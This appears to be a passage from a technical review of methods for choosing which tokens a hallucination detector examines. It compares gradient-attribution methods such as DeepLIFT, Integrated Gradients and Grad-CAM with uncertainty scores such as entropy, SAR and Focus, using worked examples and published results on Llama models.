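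Shrikumar and colleagues also propose a more elaborate rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, RevealCancel gives each input half the credit, whereas the Rescale rule gives all of it to the smaller input.

### Products of two inputs

The Linear and Rescale rules do not cover multiplying two changing quantities. Such products are common in language models, and they also cause problems for gradients. For example, when the inputs of $f = x_1 x_2$ change from a baseline of zeros to (2, 3), the output rises from 0 to 6.

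The gradient for $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$, which is 3, and the gradient for $x_2$ is the value of $x_1$, which is 2. Input × Gradient therefore gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ to $x_1$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$ to $x_2$. The contributions add up to 12, twice the actual change, because the method assigns the full change to each input even though the change depends on both.

Integrated Gradients follows the line $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. Along this line, the gradient for $x_1$ grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so $x_1$ contributes $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The gradient for $x_2$ averages 1, so $x_2$ contributes $3 \times 1 = 3$. The total is 6, as completeness requires.

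DeepLIFT can give the same answer if it has a suitable extra rule. *MambaLIFT* uses a symmetric rule for products, which multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's real and baseline values:

$$\Delta(ab) = \frac{b + b'}{2}\,\Delta a + \frac{a + a'}{2}\,\Delta b$$

In the example, this gives $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ and $1 \times 3 = 3$. An implementation that uses the ordinary gradient for products would give 6 and 6, even if it followed DeepLIFT's rules everywhere else. The surplus in their sum is always $\Delta a \times \Delta b$, so it is small when either factor stays close to its baseline value and large when both move far from it.

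### DeepLIFT inside a transformer

Language models such as Llama are transformers, and much of what happens in a transformer layer is neither a weighted sum nor an activation function with one input. In the attention step, each position $t$ has a query vector $q_t$, and each position $i$ that it can read has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The attention output at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

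where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so the formula contains two products of changing quantities with a softmax between them. The layer also normalises its hidden states and, in Llama models, multiplies two branches together in the small network that follows attention. DeepLIFT's original rules cover the operations of such a layer as follows:

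| Operation in a Llama layer | Covered by the Linear or Rescale rule? |
|---|---|
| Multiplying by fixed weights, adding a layer's result to its input | Yes, Linear |
| The activation function of the small network | Yes, Rescale |
| Multiplying queries by keys | No, both factors change |
| Softmax over the attention scores | No, each output depends on all the scores |
| Multiplying attention weights by values | No, both factors change |
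| Normalisation | No, each output depends on the whole vector |
| Multiplying the two branches of the small network | No, both factors change |

LAFaCT's proxy classifier, by contrast, consists of weighted sums, a ReLU activation ($\max(0, z)$) and a final conversion to a probability. If that conversion is a sigmoid, the two original rules cover the entire proxy. The attribution must then pass through 16 transformer layers to reach the embeddings of Llama-2-7B, and the rules do not fully cover those layers.

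The attention softmax can saturate, as an activation function can. Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 0 and 0 on the baseline, and 4 and 0 on the real answer. The first token's attention weight rises from 0.50 to 0.98, but on the real answer the slope of that weight with respect to the token's score is only $0.982 \times 0.018 \approx 0.018$. Multiplying this slope by the score's change of 4 gives 0.07, while the actual rise is 0.48. An implementation of DeepLIFT that uses the ordinary gradient for this softmax has the same saturation problem there as Input × Gradient.

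Shrikumar and colleagues discuss softmax only as the last step of a classifier. They avoid it by attributing the scores that go into it and subtracting the average contribution over all classes. This does not work for a softmax in the middle of a network, which the attribution has to pass through.

Normalisation causes a different error. Llama models divide each hidden state by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared numbers. For a hidden state with only two numbers, 3 and 4, the root mean square is about 3.54, so the first output is about 0.85 before the learned scaling. Input × Gradient assigns +0.54 of this output to the first number and −0.54 to the second. These contributions add up to zero because doubling both numbers would leave the output unchanged. Their L2 norm is 0.77, so a method that combines them as LAFaCT does would still give a substantial score.

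Most of the rules for these operations come from work on a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output value and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among each unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. In a network with piecewise linear activation functions, LRP gives the same scores as Input × Gradient, according to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT.

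The rules for transformers differ considerably. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes versions that treat the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, so that relevance flows only through the value vectors. This restores conservation of the total, but if "capital" affected the verdict mainly by directing attention towards "Sydney", it would get no credit for that. Another version, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that software can compute AttnLRP as Input × Gradient with modified rules for products, normalisation and activation functions, while its softmax rule follows from the ordinary gradient. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) passes relevance through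 normalisation unchanged, assuming that normalisation only rescales the numbers.

### How far DeepLIFT differs from Input × Gradient on a Llama model

Two implementations of DeepLIFT can therefore give different scores for the same transformer, depending on which operations have a difference-based rule and which use the ordinary gradient. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* notes that DeepLIFT's public implementation leaves the gradient unmodified for some operations. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), which applied DeepLIFT to BERT, an early transformer, reports that the programming library PyTorch could not modify the backward pass of modules as complex as BERT's, so the researchers had to write that pass themselves.

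In the extreme case, where every nonlinear operation uses its ordinary gradient, DeepLIFT reduces to

$$A_i = (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is Input × Gradient with an explicit baseline. If the padding embedding is close to zero, the two methods give nearly the same scores. An implementation that applies the Rescale rule to activation functions but not to softmax, normalisation or products would fall between this and a complete DeepLIFT.

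*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Huang and Chan ran DeepLIFT and Input × Gradient on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B using Inseq, a software toolkit for attributing generated text. One of their tests removes the highest-scoring words from a text step by step and measures how readily the model's classification flips. Averaged over three datasets, DeepLIFT scored 0.2655 on Llama and 0.2610 on Mistral, and Input × Gradient scored nearly the same, at 0.2648 and 0.2604. Integrated Gradients differed more, at 0.2454 and 0.2517.

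The two methods may have near-identical averages because they ranked the words almost identically, but different rankings could also produce such averages. On another test, which used biographies, the methods scored 0.600 and 0.482 on one of the models, so they clearly differed there.

Wang and colleagues wrote their code in PyTorch but do not say which implementation of DeepLIFT they used or how it handles attention, normalisation and products. In LAFaCT, replacing DeepLIFT with Input × Gradient lowered the AUROC by 0.2 to 2.1 points, so the two versions were not identical. Their different baselines alone could explain some or all of that gap.

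### Grad-CAM for images and for text

Grad-CAM was made for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each place. Grad-CAM uses the gradients flowing into the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of the image regions that matter for a prediction (*Grad-CAM*, 2016).

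Let $u_{pk}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, in a grid with $Z$ positions. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight for each feature map, and then uses these weights to combine the maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_{pk}}, \qquad M_p = \max\!\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k\, u_{pk}\right)$$

The score $M_p$ is high where the maps that raise the output are strongly active. Grad-CAM is not complete, because it replaces the gradient at each position with an average and discards negative totals.

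For text, a layer's hidden states can replace the feature maps. Each token then corresponds to a position in the image, and each dimension of the hidden states corresponds to one feature map. The formula gives one score per token, so an L2 norm is unnecessary.

If one applies the substitution at the layer that LAFaCT's standard proxy uses, Grad-CAM would give nonzero scores to tokens whose states the proxy doesn't use. The proxy uses only the last token's state, so Input × Gradient would give all other tokens a score of zero, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient into weights that all tokens share. The score of "Sydney" would show how far its hidden state points in the direction that raises the factual probability at the full stop. This could help find suspicious tokens, but it would not explain how the proxy calculated its estimate.

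Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero. If the target is the factual probability, a token that lowers it can therefore get a score of zero, which would hide the words that count against the answer. Attributing the probability of a hallucination instead would reverse the signs. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they adapted Grad-CAM, so it is unclear which layer they used or whether they set negative totals to zero.

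Huang and Chan document one way to carry the idea over to language models. Their method, Grad-ELLM, explains the raw score $l_t$ that the model gives to the next token before the final softmax. It works with the attention output $o_t$ at the position that predicts this token. The importance of each number $c$ in that output is its gradient, and the score of token $i$ at one layer combines this with the token's value vector:

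$$w_c = \frac{\partial l_t}{\partial o_t[c]}, \qquad H_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\right)$$

The value vectors serve as the feature maps, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the predicting position attends to token $i$. Suppose the target is the score for "Sydney", each value vector has only two numbers, and the gradients are 0.5 and −0.2. If "Australia" has $\lambda = 1$ and the value vector (1, 0.5), its score is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. If "capital" has $\lambda = 0.5$ and the value vector (0.4, 1.5), its sum is $0.5 \times (0.2 - 0.3) = -0.05$, so its score is set to 0.

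Huang and Chan compute $\lambda_i$ by rescaling the similarities between query and keys to run from 0 for the least similar token to 1 for the most similar. They use these instead of the model's actual attention weights because softmax tends to concentrate nearly all the weight on a few tokens. Rescaling spreads the scores more widely, but a token can then get a high score even if the model gave it almost no attention. With the actual attention weights, but not the rescaled ones, the sums before negative values are removed would add up to $\sum_c w_c\, o_t[c]$, which is Input × Gradient applied to the attention output.

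Grad-ELLM then adds up the scores over several layers. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers that performed best for each model and dataset, so a different task might need a different number. One could adapt the method to LAFaCT by replacing the next-token score with the factual probability and using the attention outputs at the last token of the answer. With or without this change, the scores belong to positions and not strictly to words, because by the middle layers the value vector at "Sydney" also contains information from the words before it.

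### Forward and backward passes

The methods differ most in cost through the number of times they run the network. Huang and Chan measured the average time to attribute a prediction about one film review:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.63 s | 0.80 s |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | 0.95 s | 1.35 s |
| Integrated Gradients, $m$ steps | $m$ | $m$ | 6.45 s ($m = 16$) | 9.05 s ($m = 16$) |
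| Grad-ELLM | 1 | 1, down to the lowest layer used | 0.32 s | 0.38 s |

DeepLIFT needs a second forward pass to get the network's values on the baseline. Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for every point on the line, plus another forward pass on the baseline if the user checks completeness. With 16 steps, it took only 10 to 11 times as long as Input × Gradient, probably because the software processed eight steps at once. The gap would be much wider at the 100 or more steps that Sundararajan and colleagues needed for translation.

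LAFaCT needs less computation than would be expected from these figures, because it passes through only half of the language model and attributes a single number for the whole answer. Replacing DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients would still multiply the computation needed for the attribution step.

### The theoretical argument for DeepLIFT in LAFaCT

Wang and colleagues prefer DeepLIFT on theoretical grounds. They argue that it handles saturated regions, where ordinary gradients vanish, and that it avoids the heavy computation and discretisation error of Integrated Gradients.

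The saturation argument holds for the proxy classifier. If one of its ReLU units receives 3 on the padding baseline and −1 on the answer, its output falls from 3 to 0. The ordinary gradient at −1 is zero, so this unit adds nothing to the Input × Gradient score, while the Rescale rule gives it a multiplier of 0.75. With 512 such units, the difference could easily change which tokens rank highest.

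The sigmoid at the end of the proxy can also saturate, but correcting for this has less effect. If padding has a factual probability of 0.70 and the answer has 0.01, the Rescale multiplier is about 13 times the ordinary gradient. Every contribution passes through this one sigmoid, so all of them grow by the same factor and the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The correction can change only the number of tokens that Top-p keeps.

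The saturation argument for DeepLIFT holds in the transformer layers only if the software has difference-based rules for softmax, normalisation and products. Saturation also cannot explain an advantage over Integrated Gradients, which, like DeepLIFT, gives the correct score of 1 in the saturation example.

Integrated Gradients requires a lot of computation. It also has a discretisation error, which users can measure by comparing the sum of the contributions with the change in the output, and reduce by taking more steps. Wang and colleagues report neither the number of steps they used nor how closely the sum matched the change in the output, so readers cannot tell whether this error affected their comparison.

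They also write that DeepLIFT avoids "path-dependent artifacts". It does avoid choosing a path between the baseline and the input, but its scores depend on something else: how the network breaks a calculation into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks that always produce the same output. With $R(z) = \max(0, z)$, they are

$$f = R\big(R(x_1) - 1 - R(x_2)\big), \qquad g = R\big(R(x_1 - 1) - R(x_2)\big)$$

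At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zeros, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. The contributions are:

| Method | Network $f$: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Network $g$: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same result for both networks because it uses only the gradients of the overall function. DeepLIFT's attributions are complete in both cases, but its score for $x_2$ is twice as high in one network as in the other. Two training runs could in principle produce proxies that make identical predictions but for which DeepLIFT selects different tokens.

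LAFaCT also departs from DeepLIFT's original design by attributing the probability that comes out of a sigmoid, which weakens the theoretical argument. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend attributing the raw score that goes into the sigmoid instead. In their example, the raw score is $x_1 + x_2$ and the baseline is zero, so the probability starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5. When $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, $x_1$ gets a contribution of 0.5. When both are 100, each gets 0.25, so the contribution of $x_1$ has halved although its value has doubled.

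The L2 norm and softmax that follow make the scores add up to 1, whether or not the original contributions added up to the change in the proxy's estimate. The scores used to select the tokens therefore no longer have the completeness that Wang and colleagues cite as an advantage of DeepLIFT.

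## Choosing tokens by the model's uncertainty

LAFaCT needs labelled answers, a trained proxy and a backward pass through half of the language model to select tokens with DeepLIFT. A selector based on uncertainty needs no labels or gradients and almost no extra computation, because it uses probabilities the model already computes when generating text. Wang and colleagues tried several such selectors in LAFaCT.

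### Log-probability and entropy

A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote. It is never above zero, so researchers usually reverse the sign to give unexpected tokens high scores:

$$s_n = -\log P(x_n \mid x_{<n})$$

Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the tokens $v$ that it could have written at that point:

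$$H_n = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{<n}) \log P(v \mid x_{<n})$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and $\log k$ when $k$ tokens share it equally.

Suppose a model is even surer of the Sydney answer than in the earlier example. It gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, "Canberra" 0.02 and "Melbourne" 0.01. After the comma it gives "the" 0.20 and five other openings, such as "which" and "home", 0.16 each. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

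| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| the (after the comma) | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

Both scores rank a harmless article far above the word that makes the answer false. A selector that keeps the most uncertain tokens would therefore miss the false word here, because the model was confident in it, and select the article, which reflects only a choice of wording.

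Log-probability and entropy can disagree when the model samples an unlikely token. If the model drew "Canberra", the negative log-probability would be 3.91, while the entropy would still be 0.15. Ranking tokens by log-probability would then mark the correct word as the most suspicious in the answer.

The term "entropy" has other meanings in this literature. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses "predictive entropy" for the sum of $s_n$ over an answer, and Kang and colleagues use "entropy" for an average over several sampled answers. Unlike $H_n$, neither quantity gives each token a score.

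Log-probability works with any service that exposes token probabilities, but entropy is only approximate if the service returns only a few candidate tokens. Kang and colleagues note that methods without training are less prone to the biases of a particular dataset and are generally more robust when the type of question changes.

### Confident falsehoods

Models sometimes give confident wrong answers even to questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They generated six answers to each question from two trivia datasets and kept the questions that a model got right all six times. They then asked these questions again with other text in front, such as an instruction to be accurate or a description of a persona. The models now got between 3.7% and 13.9% wrong. Llama, for example, had correctly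 named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the setup. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports a similar figure for Mistral in one setting, where about 20% of hallucinations had a probability above 0.5. A probability of 0.5 is a low threshold for confidence. Its negative log-probability is 0.69, about 23 times that of "Sydney" in the table, so errors as confident as "Sydney" are probably rarer.

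The range of 9% to 43% applies only to errors on known questions. On TriviaQA, one of the datasets, Llama failed all six attempts at each of 7,356 questions. Another 15,829 questions counted as known, and with the most natural prompts it got 5.2% of those wrong, or about 825. Those 825 were only about a tenth of the combined total of failed questions and errors on known ones. The other nine tenths may also include confident falsehoods, since a model that has learned a false fact can output it with as much confidence as a true one.

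Simhi and colleagues also found that some methods for reducing hallucinations work well on average but fail disproportionately on confident errors. A classifier they trained on hidden states for these cases did 1% to 5% better than general-purpose methods. This suggests hidden states contain some sign of confident errors, though perhaps not a strong one.

### Uncertainty about wording

Duan and colleagues illustrate the opposite mistake with the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" A model answers "density of an object". The word "density" carries the meaning, but "of" contributes a very large share of the uncertainty, probably because the answer could have ended after "density".

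To see how common this is, they used the model OPT-13B to generate ten answers to each question in CoQA, a dataset of questions about short passages. They measured each token's relevance by deleting it and checking how much the meaning changed. Most tokens had low relevance, and together these tokens accounted for most of the uncertainty.

However, Duan and colleagues summed the uncertainty within each relevance group, so their result partly reflects the number of irrelevant tokens. The result matters for a detector that sums uncertainty over the whole answer. It does not show that a typical irrelevant token is more uncertain than a typical relevant one, which would matter for selecting individual tokens. High entropy can have other harmless causes, such as a choice between two valid next steps in a calculation.

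### Why uncertainty falls after the first token of a false name

Names often take several tokens, and the uncertainty tends to be concentrated in the first. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, give the example of a biography with the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", in which the date is right and the place is wrong. Suppose that the model splits the place name into three tokens with these invented probabilities:

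| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ramos | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| Me | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| jia | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The model chooses between possible birthplaces when it generates the token "Ramos". After that token, few continuations make a real place name, so the next two tokens are easy to predict. Their high probabilities show that they fit the name, but give little information about whether the birthplace is correct.

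Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this effect on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. They recomputed the probabilities for answers from three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model's answers contained between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated passages, and the median passage was six to eight tokens long. For each position in a passage, they tested how well entropy, perplexity, the probability of the chosen token and several statistics of the raw scores separated hallucinated tokens from all others.

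Entropy and perplexity reached an AUROC of nearly 80% at the first token of a passage on all four models. At later positions, every signal was only slightly better than guessing. Entropy showed the clearest difference between first and later tokens. These results are averages, and first-token detection worked far better in some answers than in others.

Part of the 80% may come from the choice of comparison. The first token of a name is harder to predict than the rest even when the name is true, but Snel and Oh compared the first hallucinated tokens with all tokens outside hallucinated passages, including the middles and ends of true names. They also looked at other tokens by position, but counted from the start of the answer rather than the start of each name. A comparison with the first tokens of true names would show how much of the signal comes from falsehood.

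An uncertainty-based selector is therefore likely to pick "Ramos" and leave out "Me" and "jia". If the selected tokens are highlighted for a reader, software could extend the highlight to the whole name. The problem is harder for a detector that reads hidden states. The model computes the hidden state at "Ramos" before the rest of the name is in the text, so that state can at most anticipate the rest. Only the hidden state at "jia" draws on the complete name, and the selector would probably discard it.

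### First-token confidence

If uncertainty is concentrated where an answer begins to name something, that one position may be enough to judge a short answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 most probable candidates for the first token with content, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy $H$ of the result. Their confidence score is

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

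The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability, and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

They tested it on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main alternative was to sample ten further answers, group them by meaning with a separate model, and measure how many agreed with the original answer. The average AUROCs were as follows, in per cent:

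| Method | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 87.5 | 76.4 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 83.9 | 74.8 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 1 | 70.5 | 69.5 |

First-token confidence did better than agreement in meaning for all six combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Gabriel and Wang therefore describe the two methods as matching. Adding agreement to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by only 2.1 points on average, so the ten extra answers added little information beyond the first token of a single answer.

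Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that the method has limits. They don't expect it to identify false answers that the model gives high probability. With the Sydney example's probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the score would be about 0.97, so the false answer would look almost certain. They also tested only short English answers from three fairly small models, did not compare the score with the probability of the whole answer, and used another language model to check which answers were correct.

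The method also depends on where the name appears in the reply. Gabriel and Wang find the first token with content by skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". This finds the right token when the reply is just "Sydney", but in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" it apparently finds "The", whose entropy depends on how the model might have opened the sentence. Applying the score to longer answers would require finding the important token first, which is the original problem.

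### SAR's relevance weights

Several methods try to reduce the effect of wording by combining uncertainty with an estimate of each token's importance. Duan and colleagues call theirs Shifting Attention to Relevance, or SAR. A separate sentence-comparison model measures the similarity $g$ between the question with its full answer $x$ and the same text without token $i$, written $x_{\setminus i}$. The relevance $R_i$ then weights the token's negative log-probability:

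$$R_i = 1 - g(x, x_{\setminus i}), \qquad \mathrm{SAR}_i = s_i \, \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}$$

Wang and colleagues' comparison of selectors for LAFaCT includes these relevance weights under the name "semantic importance".

Suppose deleting "Sydney" gives a relevance of 0.40 and deleting the second "the" gives 0.02. Since SAR divides all the relevances in an answer by the same sum, multiplying $s_i$ by $R_i$ is enough to compare two tokens:

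| Confidence in "Sydney" | Token | Negative log-probability | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Sydney | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.065 |
| 0.85 | the (probability 0.30) | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| 0.97 | Sydney | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.012 |
| 0.97 | the (probability 0.20) | 1.61 | 0.02 | 0.032 |

In the milder case, the weights move "Sydney" ahead of "the". In the more confident case, "the" still ranks higher, even though "Sydney" has 20 times the relevance, because the uncertainty for "Sydney" is so close to zero.

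Relevance can also miss important words. Yeh and colleagues found that deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" from a text about Santa Cruz barely changed the similarity, so both tokens got low weights. The remaining word was enough to convey the name. This is a particular problem for multi-token names, where many factual errors occur.

The token weights slightly improve the scoring of whole answers. Duan and colleagues tested four chat models on two question sets. The average AUROC was 64.4% for log-probabilities averaged over the answer, 67.5% for their plain sum and 67.8% with the relevance weights. A sentence-level version, which compares several sampled answers, reached 72.7%. The full SAR method combines the token weights with this comparison, so its results are weak evidence of how well it selects tokens.

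Training on labels can still make a large difference. Kang and colleagues tested full SAR on Llama-3-8B, where it scored 80.4% on TriviaQA and 76.8% on GSM8K, against 85.0% and 81.5% for SAPLMA, a classifier trained on labelled hidden states. But SAR scored slightly higher than SAPLMA on longer biographies, at 67.4% against 65.1%.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the meanings of the words that the model could have written. As Yeh and colleagues describe it, a separate language-inference model compares the token in its context with the ten most probable alternatives. It puts those that support the same claim in a set $E$ and those that contradict it in a set $C$. The score leaves out alternatives that do neither:

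$$\mathrm{CCP}_n = -\log \frac{\sum_{v \in E} P(v \mid x_{<n})}{\sum_{v \in E \cup C} P(v \mid x_{<n})}$$

This addresses the earlier problem of distinguishing a choice between "big" and "huge" from a choice between "big" and "small". Suppose the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. An ideal comparison puts "big" and "huge" together in $E$, so the score is 0. With "big" and "small", only half of the probability supports the chosen claim, so the score is 0.69.

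In the Sydney answer, "which" and "home" do not contradict "the", so the score of "the" drops from 1.61 to 0. "Canberra" and "Melbourne" contradict "Sydney", so "Sydney" keeps its score of 0.03, which is low because the two alternatives have a combined probability of only 0.03.

That may still be useful for selection, because "Sydney" now ranks above "the". A selector that keeps the highest-ranked tokens could pass "Sydney" to a second network, which could classify its hidden state. But if the model had written "Canberra" with the same confidence, "Canberra" would have the same score, so the score alone could not show which answer was false.

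### Focus

*Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) combines three corrections in a method called Focus. The method scores only keywords, which language-processing software identifies by their grammatical role or as part of a name. It also adjusts the probabilities for how common each token is in general text, so that a rare name doesn't look unlikely just because the alternatives are more common words. Lastly, it passes uncertainty on from earlier keywords to later ones.

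In the version that Yeh and colleagues tested, a token outside the keyword list scores 0, and keyword $i$ scores

$$y_i = h_i + 0.9 \sum_{j<i} \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{k<i} a_{ik}}\, y_j$$

Here $h_i$ combines the token's negative log-probability with its entropy, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to the earlier token $j$. If the model was uncertain about one detail and then built on it, some of that uncertainty is added to the scores of the later details. In a footballer's biography, for example, "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" had low uncertainty when scored by log-probability alone, but Focus flagged it because it followed the false phrase "Ukrainian club".

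Focus excludes "the" in the Sydney answer, but does little to flag "Sydney". Even if $h_i$ is the sum of the two uncertainty scores, it is only 0.18 for "Sydney", and that score can rise only if the model was unsure of an earlier keyword. Passing uncertainty forward helps find errors that follow from an uncertain beginning, but not errors the model made confidently from the start.

These refinements do not reliably help in judging whole answers either. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) includes one set of results over 12 datasets in which Focus averages 0.392, perplexity 0.385 and claim-conditioned probability 0.332, where higher is better. Focus also needs the model's internal attention patterns, so it cannot be used with a service that provides only probabilities.

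### Tests on hallucinated entities

Yeh and colleagues tested whether these scores can find the false parts of a text. They took 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided them into 18,785 short units, which they call entities, although these include neutral words such as "he" and "on". GPT-4o labelled the units using existing true-or-false judgements about the facts in each biography, and the researchers checked the labels. About 15% of the units were hallucinated. With probabilities from Llama-3-8B, the results were as follows, in per cent:

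| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 57 | 18 | 74 |
| Entropy | 57 | 17 | 86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 57 | 15 | 100 |
| SAR | 67 | 26 | 51 |
| Focus | 78 | 38 | 66 |

Precision is the share of flagged units that were false, and recall is the share of false units that the method flagged. Both depend on a threshold, which Yeh and colleagues set to give each method its best balance of the two. Claim-conditioned probability had a precision of 15% and a recall of 100%, the same as flagging every unit. Log-probability and entropy were only slightly more selective. Larger models generally did no better, and the choice of score mattered more than the choice among the 17 models tested.

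Two features of the test could make uncertainty look like a weaker sign of error than it is. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but other models supplied the probabilities, so the scores measure how unlikely the text was under those models, not ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues also averaged the scores over all the tokens in a unit. With the invented probabilities for "Ramos Mejia", the first token scores 1.90 but the average is only 0.71. Taking the highest score in each unit might have preserved more of the first-token signal that Snel and Oh found.

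Uncertainty scores also make errors that depend on a word's position in the sentence. Of the first six words of a sentence, 9% were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. But the models were less confident at the start of a sentence and overconfident towards the end, so log-probability raised more false alarms early in the sentence and missed more errors late in it. Focus missed fewer of the late errors because it passes uncertainty forward, but it also wrongly flagged more true details there.

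The keyword filter probably accounts for part of Focus's lead. About 31% of proper nouns and 34% of other nouns were hallucinated, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words, so even a method that flagged every noun and ignored uncertainty would do better than guessing. Focus also often flagged accurate names, such as "American" and "A Bronx Tale". These false alarms are a serious fault in a tool meant to show readers which words are wrong. They matter less in a selector like LAFaCT's, which only has to find the tokens that determine whether an answer is true, because a second network can then judge the answer.

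## Which choice of tokens gives the better error detector

To compare ways of choosing tokens, Wang and colleagues changed the rule that decides which hidden states reach the second stage of LAFaCT and kept the rest of the detector. They tried four attribution methods, two uncertainty scores (log-probability and entropy) and SAR's relevance weights (semantic importance). Two further versions made no selection: one passed on every token of the answer and the other only the last. The AUROCs were as follows, in per cent:

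| Tokens passed to the second stage | Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 81.97 | 83.50 | 80.12 | 84.32 |
| Last token | 84.61 | 82.14 | 83.82 | 83.56 |
| Log-probability | 82.89 | 83.22 | 83.32 | 84.30 |
| Entropy | 82.77 | 82.41 | 82.96 | 83.84 |
| Semantic importance | 85.02 | 84.34 | 85.35 | 86.25 |
| Input × Gradient | 87.31 | 86.84 | 87.14 | 87.11 |
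| Grad-CAM | 85.18 | 86.02 | 85.67 | 86.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 86.45 | 87.22 | 88.02 | 89.06 |
| DeepLIFT | 88.23 | 87.07 | 88.50 | 89.25 |

DeepLIFT scored 3.9 to 5.5 points above the two uncertainty selectors and about 3 points above semantic importance. Integrated Gradients beat DeepLIFT in one column, by 0.15 points. Grad-CAM was the weakest attribution method, and in three columns it scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points above semantic importance, which needs neither gradients nor labels.

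Selecting tokens by attribution or semantic importance clearly beats not selecting them, but Wang and colleagues draw this conclusion about selection in general, and it does not hold for uncertainty. In every column, the better of "all tokens" and "last token" scored higher than both uncertainty selectors, though by only 0.02 to 1.7 points. Taking the better of two results slightly favors the versions without selection, but the last token alone still averaged 83.5% over the four columns, compared with 83.4% for log-probability and 83.0% for entropy.

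Log-probability and entropy probably gave similar results because Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for all answers. With greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable token, so that token has a low log-probability only when the probability is spread over several tokens, which also makes the entropy high. The two selectors must therefore have chosen many of the same tokens.

### How much of the gap could be chance

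Wang and colleagues averaged each result over three random seeds, and each seed also determined how the data was split, so each result is an average over three test sets. A TruthfulQA test set has roughly 204 answers. If half of them are false, the standard error on one test set, using the common Hanley–McNeil approximation, is about 2.5 points for an AUROC of 88% and about 2.9 points for an AUROC of 83%.

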